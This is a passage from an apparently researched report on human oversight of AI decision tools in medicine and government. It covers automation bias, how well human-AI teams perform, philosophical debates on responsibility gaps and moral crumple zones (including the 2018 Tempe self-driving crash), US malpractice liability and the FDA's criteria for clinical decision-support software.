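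A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before using AI, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% after it was removed. Among less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% afterwards, which was not a statistically significant change from the original rate. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about another study, also describes that study's results as reassuring.

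The Norwegian results do not refute the Polish ones. For experienced doctors, they are compatible with anything from 24% lower to 12% higher odds of finding a polyp after AI use, so a moderate loss remains possible. The studies also measured different things. The Norwegian study tested doctors who had gone back to working without AI, while the Polish study covered examinations done without AI just after it had become part of the routine. Endoscopists who expect AI help with the next patient may look less carefully at the current one. That would be a change in behaviour, which is probably easier to reverse than a loss of skill. Either would make the doctor a weaker check on the AI, so a hospital should repeat its tests of unassisted performance after introducing a tool.

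### Green's argument against relying on oversight

Ben Green (2021), a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies on the human oversight of government algorithms and, drawing on earlier evidence of this kind, identified two flaws. First, people are generally unable to provide the oversight that the policies require. Second, the policies therefore legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can answer criticism of an algorithm by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. This gives the public a false sense of security and lets vendors and agencies avoid accountability for the harm.

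In the constructed example, a benefits agency's system wrongly rejects 50 of every 1,000 applicants. The agency can truthfully announce that a trained official reviews every decision, even if 49 of those rejections are still wrong after review. The announcement makes it easier to keep the system, and the next complaint will probably be about the official.

Green would replace human oversight with "institutional oversight" as the main safeguard. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide empirical evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review these justifications through a democratic process, and the agency could not adopt the algorithm without approval.

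Defenders of oversight can reply that most of the failures come from bad working conditions, which organisations can change. Green himself gives the example of overseers with many cases and a tight schedule, in a *Financial Times* article excerpted by the Ford School (2025). Removing the official would also leave all 50 errors in place. The reply depends on whether better working conditions improve people's judgement, and the evidence on that is mixed.

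**Training.** Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who had encountered a system's errors during training became better at spotting them later. The 20-hour course in the Pakistani trial did not fully protect its participants from being misled by the system's errors, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it is unclear how much the course helped. Practice on the mistakes of the particular tool a doctor will use seems more promising than a general course in how language models work, and a hospital can build the exercises from its own records of past errors.

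**Interface design** has stronger support. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 doctors trained in AI. Researchers again planted errors in three of six recommendations, this time from ChatGPT-5.1. Half of the doctors also saw the chatbot's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating averaged from three other language models and shown with a traffic light. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

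Part of that gain may be specific to the experiment. Other models can readily disagree with an error that a researcher inserted by hand, but they might make the same error as ChatGPT when it arises naturally, and the red light would then stay off when the doctor needs it most. Another common design remedy is to explain the output. Sánchez is sceptical of explanations that software constructs after the fact, since they can increase trust without helping doctors distinguish good advice from bad.

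**Independent first judgements** are meant to prevent anchoring, in which an initial suggestion draws people's attention to the evidence that fits it. A judge who sees a high risk score first, for example, may focus on the parts of the file that support it. Sterz and colleagues therefore mention having overseers form a view before they see the output. *From Tool to Teammate* tested whether it matters if clinicians see the AI's opinion before or after forming their own, using a chatbot customised for working with them. Compared with clinicians using conventional resources, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 9.9 percentage points higher and those who saw it second scored 6.8 points higher. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant.

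That result gives no reason to expect doctors to score better on average if they judge first. But an average can hide a trade-off, because doctors who have already committed to a judgment may resist both wrong and right advice, raising both *c* and *f*. If doctors recorded their first impressions, an investigator could at least see whether the tool had changed a doctor's mind.

**Selective review** concentrates human effort where errors are likely. Suppose a screening method selects 100 of the 1,000 constructed cases, and these contain 30 of the 50 errors. The same overseer would catch 12 of them and wrongly override one or two correct outputs. About 39 errors would remain, after a tenth of the work. If the extra time per case raised the share of errors caught from 40% to 70%, about 30 would remain. Nobody will see any of the 20 errors outside the selected group unless the organisation also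 checks a random sample.

Sterz and colleagues describe one way to make the selection. The system produces a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set contains only one answer, the system uses that answer. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. For some tasks, restricting the person's choice in this way has made the joint decisions more accurate.

The MASAI trial, which Sánchez reviews, provides evidence that radiologists can do fewer readings without worse results. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported mammogram reading or to the standard reading by two radiologists. AI support reduced the reading workload by 44%, and radiologists using it found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI support. The trial did not measure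 deaths from breast cancer.

These results weaken Green's claim that people cannot oversee AI effectively, at least for well-designed arrangements in medicine. They weaken his claim about legitimacy less, because a rule that merely requires human oversight gives an agency no reason to choose the arrangements that work. The defenders' best evidence comes from measuring performance, which is close to what Green wants agencies to do before they start using AI.

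### When the AI is more accurate than its overseer

The standard reference on combined performance is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the pair did not outperform the better of the two working alone. Product claims often blur these two comparisons.

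*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that human-AI pairs outperformed humans alone by 0.64 standard deviations but fell short of the better partner alone by 0.23. Adding the AI improved on the human's result by 0.46 when the human was the better partner, but adding the human worsened the AI's result by 0.54 when the AI was better. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the pairs' average loss against the better partner disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023, and that pairs tended to lose on decisions but gain on creating content.

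*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro and Almaatouq, October 2026) introduced an automated meta-analysis that adds new studies as they appear. Its results show the same broad pattern as before, with human-AI pairs doing better than humans alone but worse than the better of the two partners.

Recent medical studies fit the same pattern, with some variation. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors had the correct diagnosis in their top three in an adjusted 74.6% of consultations with AI and 62.3% without. *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography* pooled earlier studies and found that AI alone detected 89% of fractures on CT scans, unaided readers 83% and readers with AI 88%, though only three studies had tested the combination. The gap between AI alone and doctors using AI was widest in a trial by Goh and colleagues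 that Sánchez describes. Fifty doctors scored 76% on difficult written cases with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

Routine override becomes harder to justify as an AI improves. The error formula implies that review reduces errors only if the AI's error rate is above *f/(c+f)*. That threshold is about 4.8% for an overseer who catches 40% of errors (*c*) and spoils 2% of correct outputs (*f*). If the AI is wrong in only 1% of cases, an overseer with the same 2% spoil rate would do net harm even if they caught every error, removing 10 errors per 1,000 outputs and adding about 20. An overseer who caught 40% of errors would have to spoil fewer than one correct output in 250 to reduce errors overall.

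People also find it harder to stay alert as errors become rare. Sterz and colleagues note that people can be rational to turn their attention elsewhere when a system works reliably, and that those who get away with this may learn to be careless. A better AI can therefore lower *c* while raising the standard the overseer has to meet.

A less accurate person can still improve a more accurate system if the two make different mistakes and the person knows when to intervene. For example, a radiologist may have learned from the patient about an earlier operation that explains a strange shadow on the scan. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) works out how human and AI errors must be related for the two together to outperform either alone. The conditions are strict, and current models did not naturally meet them on a range of forecasting tasks. Prompting the models to err differently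 from people helped little. People also misjudge how much their own view adds. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a radiology study in which doctors gave the AI's prediction too little weight and treated it as independent of their own reading, although both came partly from the same evidence.

This is a reason to narrow the grounds for override as systems improve. A hospital could tell radiologists to overrule a very accurate tool only when they have information it lacked or can point to a specific finding on the image, and otherwise to ask a colleague for a second reading. The rule would lower *f* but would probably also prevent some correct overrides. Where a missed bleed is much worse than a false alarm, the hospital might reasonably keep allowing overrides on weaker grounds.

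This is not a reason to remove people altogether. A tool with an average error rate of 1% can still be wrong on 20% of scans from an unfamiliar machine, and the overseer in the table would prevent 64 errors per 1,000 of those scans. The hospital would discover the problem through monitoring, and someone needs the authority to switch the tool off. Some AI systems are already used without a person approving each case. Sánchez describes a trial with 900 diabetic patients in which an AI system screened for eye disease without a specialist checking its results. The system found 87.2% of those with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it, which met the targets set in advance for the US regulator.

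To choose between these arrangements, a hospital has to know how well the tool and its doctors each perform alone and how well they perform together. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found that only 36 of 67 diagnostic studies comparing doctors with and without AI also reported how the AI performed alone. Without that result, the other 31 can show that doctors benefit from a tool but not whether patients benefit from having a doctor check it.

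## Responsibility gaps and misplaced blame

If a radiologist misses a bleed because they had no time to check the AI tool's mark, it seems unfair to blame them, but there may be nobody better to blame. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines will cause harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed, and philosophers still dispute his argument.

Matthias starts with ordinary products. If you burn down your house while using a candle normally, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. An operating manual divides responsibility in the same way for complicated machines. It describes what the machine will do, and so transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator. A neural network disrupts this arrangement because its developers cannot directly inspect what it has learned and can only infer it from tests. If the network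 keeps learning in use, even those tests go out of date.

Applied to AI-assisted decisions, the argument runs as follows:

1. A person is fairly to blame for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and could foresee it.
2. For some AI errors, the decision-maker lacked that control or foresight.
3. The developer and the organisation lacked it too.
4. Nobody is therefore fairly to blame for those errors.

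Matthias treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, but the argument is much weaker for liability, which does not always depend on fault.

### How much foresight blame requires

The main objection to the first premise is that people can be to blame for a risk without foreseeing the particular harm. A driver who speeds past a school is to blame for the risk even without knowing which child will step into the road. Suppose a hospital knows that it scans 400 patients with bleeds a year and that its tool misses 5% of bleeds. Its managers can expect the tool to wrongly mark about 20 of those patients' scans "normal" each year. If they leave no working check in place, they cannot excuse themselves by saying that nobody could have predicted the error on a particular patient's scan.

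Matthias rejects statistical knowledge as an answer, because knowing that 97% of lifts run almost optimally does not guarantee that a given lift will. But a person can be blamed for negligence without knowing how a particular case will turn out, if the risk they took was unreasonable. Some risks are reasonable. Matthias describes a system for diagnosing lung cancer whose developers made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. A patient wrongly told they have cancer suffers real harm, but the developers' choice was defensible. Unpredictability therefore does not always excuse people, though there are still some harms for which nobody is to blame.

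### The person who could have disagreed

Most of Matthias's examples, such as a Mars vehicle that drives into a hole and a robot pet that runs into a child, have no human check. For a system that diagnoses cancer, he considers having an expert verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but dismisses the idea because the system is meant for places without experts.

An AI-assisted decision, by definition, involves a person who can disagree with the AI. The second premise is therefore false for a trustee who has a week to study a recommendation and can call a human adviser. It is much more plausible for a loan officer who sees only a score. Matthias himself holds that supervision is impossible when the machine has better information than its operator or works too fast to follow, and both conditions can hold even when the operator's job title is "reviewer".

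*Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) argues instead that AI can make responsibility easier to trace by recording the information considered and the options rejected. It points out that human decisions under stress have always been opaque, which is a fair reply to anyone who compares AI with an imaginary, fully transparent human. However, a record of what a system displayed does not establish that the person had a real chance to question it.

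### Earlier choices

Critics of the third premise look for blame in earlier choices. Even if the decision-maker had no real chance, somebody chose to buy the tool, keep using it and set the workload.

The argument developed largely around weapons. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) asked who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon committed what would normally be a war crime, considering the designers and the commanding officer among others. One reply is that a commander who can choose whether to deploy the weapon controls whether it does harm, even without choosing its targets. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) add that a commander with enough knowledge and training can be culpable for knowingly deploying an unpredictable system that unlawfully kills civilians. They apply the same reasoning to a manager who puts a car on public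 roads knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour well enough.

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp generalise this reply in *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023) and deny that responsibility gaps exist. In their view, either no one is to blame for the harm, or people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame. They think the real problem is machines that pose more risk than is morally acceptable.

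Tracing blame from an injury back to the purchase of the tool has limits, though. A hospital that tested the tool on its own scans and staffed the department properly may have made a good decision even if a patient was later harmed. The same injury can happen at a hospital that decided poorly by buying the tool based on a brochure. An investigator therefore has to judge the purchase by what the buyer knew or should have found out at the time.

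Sometimes no single choice looks bad enough to explain the harm. Suppose a purchasing officer learns that an AI tool is poor at detecting small bleeds, but assumes that radiologists examine every scan carefully. A department manager then shortens reading times, assuming that the tool catches the bleeds. Each assumption might be excusable, but together they leave the patient without a reliable check for small bleeds.

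Blaming the hospital as an organisation makes sense here, because it held both pieces of information and could have had a procedure for connecting them. It can apologise, pay compensation and change its procedures, and its board can explain why nobody compared the two assumptions, though critics may find such blame hollow because an organisation feels no guilt. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note that companies and bureaucracies produced gaps of this kind long before machine learning.

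### Accepting responsibility without fault

In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener argues that AI creates too much responsibility, not too little. He starts from Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. It would still be callous of the driver to say that the death has nothing to do with him. Kiener concludes that the driver is "strictly morally answerable", meaning he owes the family an explanation and an acknowledgement of his part in what happened.

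A person is answerable in this sense if they caused or contributed to a harm and had a duty to guard against that type of harm. In one of Kiener's examples, an engineer's software misclassifies a brief gap in fog as a clear road and speeds up a car whose owner has fitted tyres with poor grip. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash, so both the engineer and the owner are answerable. This kind of responsibility does not shrink as more people share it.

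The people held responsible for a real AI system could include engineers, testers, regulators, managers and users. Kiener recognises the dilemma that holding them all to account is impractical, but picking a few arbitrarily would be unfair. One way out is for someone to accept responsibility voluntarily. Kiener (2022) asked whether people can close a responsibility gap at will, and Nyholm and Lang propose that those involved in opaque healthcare AI voluntarily take on some moral responsibility for things they are not strictly to blame for.

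Voluntarily taking responsibility could help a patient who would otherwise go from office to office for an explanation. It works best when the volunteer is someone with the power to make changes, such as a chief executive who can alter staffing. If a hospital expects its most junior radiologist to "take responsibility", the voluntary act becomes another way to shift the burden onto junior staff.

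Making someone answerable for a harm still does not make them blameworthy. Kiener challenges his opponents to explain why anyone would need blame once a fair system of answering was in place. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci offer one reason, which is that people who can always avoid blame have less incentive to prevent harm. This is a good reason to look for fault where someone could have been more careful, but not to blame anyone where nobody could have been.

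### Whether a gap is a problem

Other philosophers accept that AI can cause harm for which nobody is to blame, but deny that this creates a responsibility gap. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard argues that moral responsibility is flexible enough to cover new technology. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises Tigard as reasoning that if we can trace the harm to people, we can hold them responsible. On this account, if we cannot, and machines are not fit subjects for blame, then the demand that somebody be responsible is mistaken.

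Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, questions why responsibility gaps should be a problem. Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, reads Königs as accepting that gaps exist but denying that they need trouble us, and replies that this makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. They disagree partly about the word "gap". If it means that something is missing that ought to be there, Champagne is right, but Königs could still make the same point by calling these events blameless harms.

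Simpson and Müller, whose view Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, compare AI with bridges, which occasionally collapse without anyone being culpable. They think society can accept such failures if engineers keep them as rare as technology allows and the risk to each person small. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this leaves too much to engineers, who may sincerely believe they did everything reasonable when the public would disagree. They also doubt that anyone can yet set a standard of reasonable care for AI as confidently as for bridges.

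Danaher goes further and welcomes some responsibility gaps. He focuses on tragic choices, in which every option violates a serious moral claim, as when doctors had too few ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic. Whoever chooses may feel guilty and face blame whatever they do. Danaher argues that delegating such a choice to a reliable machine can spare people this burden, provided we do not then insist on blaming a human for the result. Social insurance funds could compensate people who suffer unexpected harm.

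The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci would reply that a hospital management team that lets a machine allocate its budget remains responsible for the allocation. Danaher accepts that the team is responsible for its decision to delegate, but not that it must bear the same responsibility as if it had made the tragic choice itself. He recognises that companies could abuse this argument to escape blame. He therefore wants open discussion of whether a choice is really tragic before anyone delegates it. His argument would not excuse the missed bleed, because the question of whether the scan shows a bleed has a right answer, and finding it does not require sacrificing anyone.

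### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the debate has gone astray by treating the responsibility gap as one problem. They distinguish four:

- **Culpability:** harm occurs, but everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. This is the gap Matthias described.
- **Moral accountability:** people cannot explain their conduct to one another. A doctor may be unable to tell a patient why she reached a diagnosis, because neither she nor the developers can see how the system arrived at it.
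- **Public accountability:** citizens cannot get an explanation from a public body. Case workers lose discretion to programmers and data analysts, often at private companies that no voter can remove.
- **Active responsibility:** people do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to act on it. For example, soldiers may know the law of war but lack the training to use an AI weapon lawfully, or be unable to resist pressure from their superiors.

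A remedy for one gap may leave another open. A compensation fund could pay the patient in the missed-bleed case without telling them what went wrong. A technical explanation months later might tell them what went wrong without showing that anyone could have prevented the injury. Only active responsibility concerns what people do before the harm, so only it could have kept the patient safe.

### Meaningful human control

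Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose "meaningful human control" as a remedy, an idea that originated in debates about autonomous weapons. Their version, which Santoni de Sio developed with Jeroen van den Hoven, sets two conditions for the people, technology and organisation as a whole.

The **tracking** condition requires the arrangement to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts. For example, a hospital has radiologists read scans to protect patients. If the department speeds up whenever the queue grows, regardless of how many bleeds it misses, it is tracking a throughput target rather than patient safety.

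The **tracing** condition requires that, for each relevant action, at least one person in the chain from design to use understands the system's abilities and limits well enough. The same person must also recognise their own moral role and be able to fulfil it. The condition fails if the developer knows about the weakness on small bleeds but feels no duty to the patient, while the radiologist feels that duty but has never heard of the weakness.

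These conditions require more than an override button, and they direct attention to managers and designers as well as the person at the screen. But they are hard to audit because they do not specify how much understanding is enough, and people can disagree about whose reasons are relevant. A hospital's finance director, for example, also has reasons for wanting scans read quickly. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci leave the question of how far the approach closes the four gaps to future work.

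### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) applies the term to a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. Blaming that person protects the technology's reputation.

A responsibility gap exists when nobody can fairly be blamed, whereas in a moral crumple zone people blame the wrong person, or give one person blame that belongs largely to others. The two can be connected, because, as Danaher warns, people who think they see a gap may rush to find a scapegoat.

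Elish's examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made it worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and early headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling-water level, and the gauge operators relied on was misleading. Managers had also ignored recurring problems with a clogged filter.

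A moral crumple zone differs from ordinary scapegoating because the structure of the system helps produce it. Elish shows how certification can contribute. Under aviation rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover goes wrong, the certified software has not malfunctioned, so only the pilot appears to have failed. A hospital could create the same effect by certifying its management system, documenting that a radiologist reviews every scan, and treating each missed bleed as a departure from the documented process.

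### The death in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was crossing a road with her bicycle in Tempe, Arizona. A safety operator sat at the wheel to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. Video showed the operator looking down shortly before the impact. Within days, the city's police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and raised the possibility of charges against the operator.

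According to Elish, investigators described in their preliminary report how the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian. The Volvo's built-in safety features, which might have stopped the car in time, did not work while Uber's software was driving. In its 2019 final report, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators as contributing factors.

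The legal consequences fell mainly on the operator. In March 2019, a county prosecutor announced that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with the victim's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash, so their claim never went to trial.

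This case left no responsibility gap, because the operator could have braked, and Uber could foresee both that its experimental software would make mistakes and that a person with little to do would stop paying attention. Before the operator's guilty plea, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argued that the company also seemed to bear some moral culpability for testing unsafe features on public roads, as did the Arizona authorities for allowing the tests in order to attract technology firms.

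The operator was partly to blame, because watching the road was her job and she could have resisted looking at her phone. Elish's description fits the case better as an account of disproportionate blame, since the only criminal conviction went to the person with the least say over how the tests worked. The settlement does not correct this imbalance, because it compensated relatives without a public finding about what the company had done wrong.

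### The radiologist with time and without it

In the missed-bleed case, suppose first that the radiologist had ample time, the full scan and authority to disagree with the tool. The second premise then fails, because the radiologist had independent evidence and could have acted on it. If most competent radiologists would have seen the bleed, some blame is probably fair. The tool's "normal" mark may reduce that blame, because even experienced radiologists do much worse in experiments when a suggestion is wrong. If the bleed was too faint for a competent radiologist to see, the radiologist is not to blame, but one working without AI could have missed it too.

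Now suppose the hospital allows 20 seconds per scan, or 180 scans an hour. If a scan has 40 images, the radiologist has half a second for each, with no time left for the patient's history or the report. The radiologist still has formal authority to override the tool but little ability to know when to do so, which makes the second premise plausible.

The third premise is not true, because whoever set the pace could foresee that radiologists would end up approving the tool's marks. Most of the blame therefore falls on the managers, or on the hospital if the pace resulted from several people's decisions. If the hospital's inquiry concludes only that the radiologist "failed to identify the bleed", it has made the radiologist a moral crumple zone. The radiologist might still share some blame for signing reports month after month without objecting, but much less if they had warned the managers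 and had no realistic way to refuse.

There would be a true gap in blame only if the hospital had done much better. Suppose it had tested the tool, allowed proper reading time and monitored the results, and the tool then failed for a reason nobody could reasonably have anticipated, on a bleed that a careful radiologist could also miss. Nobody would be to blame, although the patient might still have a product liability claim. On Kiener's view, the radiologist, the hospital and the developer would still owe the patient an honest account of what happened.

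## Clinical responsibility

An honest account of the missed bleed does not compensate the patient. To seek compensation, the patient would usually bring a malpractice claim, which is a negligence claim against a health professional. The rules differ between countries and between US states, but much of the debate about AI concerns American law, so from here on the example is set in a US hospital.

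### The standard of care

The patient must show that the radiologist fell below the standard of care and that this caused the injury. Courts learn the standard mainly from expert witnesses, who testify about what a competent radiologist would have done with the same scan. Missing a bleed is not negligent in itself, since competent radiologists miss some too.

Glenn Cohen, a Harvard health law professor interviewed in *Medical Board Group Keeps AI Liability Focus On Doctors* (Payne, 2024), says AI does not change the basic questions of liability. In his view, it matters less whether automation bias or something else caused the doctor's error. A radiologist therefore cannot expect to win a case just by proving that AI also misleads other people.

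However, the tool makes it harder to say what a competent radiologist would have done. In the British breast-screening study, readers typically found most of the cancers that the AI had missed when they worked without it, but fewer than half when they worked with it. If the same is true of small bleeds, a competent radiologist would probably find this one unaided and probably miss it after seeing a "normal" mark. The radiologist then looks negligent only when compared with colleagues who read without the tool. A comparison with colleagues who used it is closer to the radiologist's real working conditions, but it would let a bad tool lower the standard of care that patients can expect. Comparing the radiologist with unaided colleagues protects patients better, but it is fair to the radiologist only if the hospital that introduced the tool shares the liability.

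The standard of care can also change as AI tools spread. The American Medical Association, the country's largest physicians' group, notes in its November 2024 policy report *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care* that many algorithms have already become the standard of care. If nearly every emergency department eventually checks head scans with AI, a patient might sue a radiologist for reading one without it.

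Even if the radiologist was careless, the patient must ordinarily show that the missed diagnosis more likely than not caused the brain damage. The patient can show this if prompt treatment would have prevented the damage in 60 of every 100 such patients. If treatment would have prevented the damage in only 40 of every 100, the claim fails under this rule, although some states allow compensation for the lost chance of a better outcome.

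### Four outcomes of one head scan

The missed-bleed case is one of four possible combinations when a scan contains a bleed:

| | Radiologist agrees with the tool | Radiologist disagrees with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| **Tool is right** and flags the bleed | The patient gets treatment and has no injury to sue over | The patient goes home untreated, and the records show that the radiologist dismissed a correct warning |
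| **Tool is wrong** and marks the scan as normal | The missed-bleed case: the patient may have claims against the radiologist, the hospital and the developer | The radiologist finds the bleed, and the patient gets treatment |

**The tool is right and the radiologist agrees.** A radiologist who accepts a correct flag without looking at the images has been careless but lucky. A malpractice claim requires an injury, but a professional body could still object to the conduct without one. Negligence law also gives the hospital no reason to investigate, so the same radiologist may later accept an incorrect flag without checking the images.

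**The tool is right and the radiologist disagrees.** This is probably the worst position for the radiologist, but being wrong does not prove negligence. Suppose the radiologist examined the flagged spot, took it for a harmless calcium deposit and recorded that. If a competent colleague could have made the same judgement, the radiologist met the standard of care. Dismissing the flag without opening the image would be much harder to defend.

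**The tool is wrong and the radiologist agrees with it.** Relying on the tool's "normal" result is a weak defence. Even the AMA, which wants to limit doctors' liability, accepts that doctors are ultimately responsible for choosing and using their tools properly, and it warns that claiming not to understand an AI system will probably weaken a doctor's defence. The tool's mistake may still help the radiologist by suggesting that the bleed was hard to see. The patient's lawyer could answer that the tool was known to be poor at detecting small bleeds, so its "normal" result was little evidence that there was no bleed.

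When an AI tool is wrong and the radiologist disagrees with it, human oversight is working as intended. Nobody sues over these cases, so case law contains little record of them, and a hospital that wants more of them has to count them itself.

False alarms can also harm patients. If the tool flags a bleed that isn't there and the radiologist agrees, another doctor might stop the patient's blood thinners, and the patient could then have a stroke. Accepting every warning is therefore unsafe, even though it may look safe to a doctor worried about lawsuits.

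That worry is reasonable. Cohen told Payne that a doctor's testimony about ignoring several alerts that could have saved the patient is "exactly the kind of evidence you would not want" a jury to hear. Jurors know what happened to the patient and may not know how often the tool raises false alarms.

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 head scans contain a bleed. The tool flags 19 of them, but also flags 98 of the 980 scans without one, so about five out of six flags are false. If a radiologist correctly dismisses all 98 false flags and wrongly dismisses one true flag, 98 of the 99 dismissals are right, but any trial will be about the missed bleed. The defence would want to show the jury the false-alarm rate, which gives the hospital another reason to measure it. If radiologists accepted every flag to protect themselves, 98 patients would face unnecessary scans or treatment.

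### Claims against the hospital and the developer

A hospital is generally liable for the negligence of a radiologist it employs. Many American radiologists are independent contractors, and a hospital is often not liable for their negligence, though a court may hold it liable if the patient reasonably believed the radiologist worked for the hospital.

The patient can also accuse the hospital itself of negligence, such as buying an unsuitable tool or leaving too little time to read scans. This would be the better claim if the hospital had allowed only 20 seconds per scan. Cohen thinks hospital systems should bear some liability if they buy or introduce AI badly.

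Published advice on governance could help to show what a careful hospital does. Becker's Hospital Review's *AMA issues AI guidance for health systems* describes an eight-step framework under which hospitals set rules for permitted and prohibited uses, establish accountability and oversight, and decide what training staff need. If a patient sued, a hospital with no such rules would have to explain why. A hospital that adopted the framework and then ignored it might be in a worse position, because the patient's lawyer could read the hospital's own policy to the jury.

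The developer is harder to sue. According to Medical Brief, Cohen expects patients to have trouble finding out how an AI product works, proposing a reasonable alternative design and proving that the AI caused the outcome. For instance, the patient could argue that the tool should have flagged fainter spots. The developer would reply that this would have produced many more false alarms, and the patient would need an expert who could show that a better balance was possible.

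Causation is particularly hard to prove because the tool affects the patient only through a radiologist's decision. To win against the developer, the patient has to show that the radiologist would have caught the bleed without the tool's "normal" mark. The best evidence would be a first impression that the radiologist recorded before seeing the mark, but few hospitals are likely to have one.

Developers may have other defences. In many states, the maker of a medical device can meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctors, so a sentence in the instructions about small bleeds might be enough. Federal device law can also block some claims under state law. NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, a slide set on a malpractice insurer's site, lists this restriction among the factors that affect whether a patient can obtain redress. European claimants will find it easier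 to claim under the revised Product Liability Directive.

There are few decided cases. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful-death case in Alabama over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. If other courts follow this reasoning, a developer could protect itself with a contract term the patient never saw. But one state's ruling on one contract does not settle the question. Martin Hilbert, a University of California, Davis professor whom Bettelheim interviewed, believes that courts around the country are moving the other way and holding companies responsible for what their AI systems do.

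### The FDA's test for decision-support software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but in 2016 Congress excluded some software that helps health professionals make decisions. The agency revised its guidance on the exclusion on 6 January 2026, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) reports, and the FDA (2026) replaced that version on 29 January. The guidance is not binding, but the exclusion is in the statute. Software is not a device if it meets all four of these criteria:

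1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse medical images or certain signals and patterns, such as heart tracings.
2. It is intended to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or clinical guidelines.
3. It is intended to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software.

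The scan-checking tool analyses images, so it fails the first criterion and is a device. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that drafts a report from the radiologist's written findings, even when it offers a single diagnosis, provided that only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. If the same software also analysed the scan, the FDA would regulate it. A hospital could therefore have a regulated tool and an unregulated one on the same screen, and a radiologist who missed the bleed could pass the error from the first to the second.

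**Independent review.** The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by describing in plain language what the software is for, what information it needs, how they built it and how it performed in clinical studies. It also recommends that the output include relevant facts about the patient and identify problems such as missing data. In one of the FDA's examples, software lists treatment options for advanced kidney disease by matching the patient's records to practice guidelines. A doctor can check the list by reading the guidelines and seeing whether the patient fits them.

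A recommendation from a neural network is harder to review. The doctor can read a summary of the training data and the validation studies, but these describe the system's performance on groups of patients, not why it recommended this drug for this patient. The FDA says that understanding how the logic was applied to the patient will help the doctor, but it lets developers meet the criterion in other ways. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) lists AI among the subjects the guidance doesn't address, although the guidance does include AI among the methods that developers may have to describe.

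The FDA considers that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation and because automation bias increases when people have to act urgently. For example, software that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart disease may be exempt from regulation, while software that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours remains a device. Covington notes that the 2022 guidance dealt with time pressure under the third criterion, and that the FDA has still not explained exactly which decisions are time-critical.

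The FDA judges time pressure by the urgency of the medical problem, but doctors can also be short of time because of their schedules. A doctor with 25 patients to see that day may have no time to read a validation study of software that recommends treatment plans for chronic back pain, even though the treatment is not urgent. The software remains outside device regulation because its developer intended it for unhurried use.

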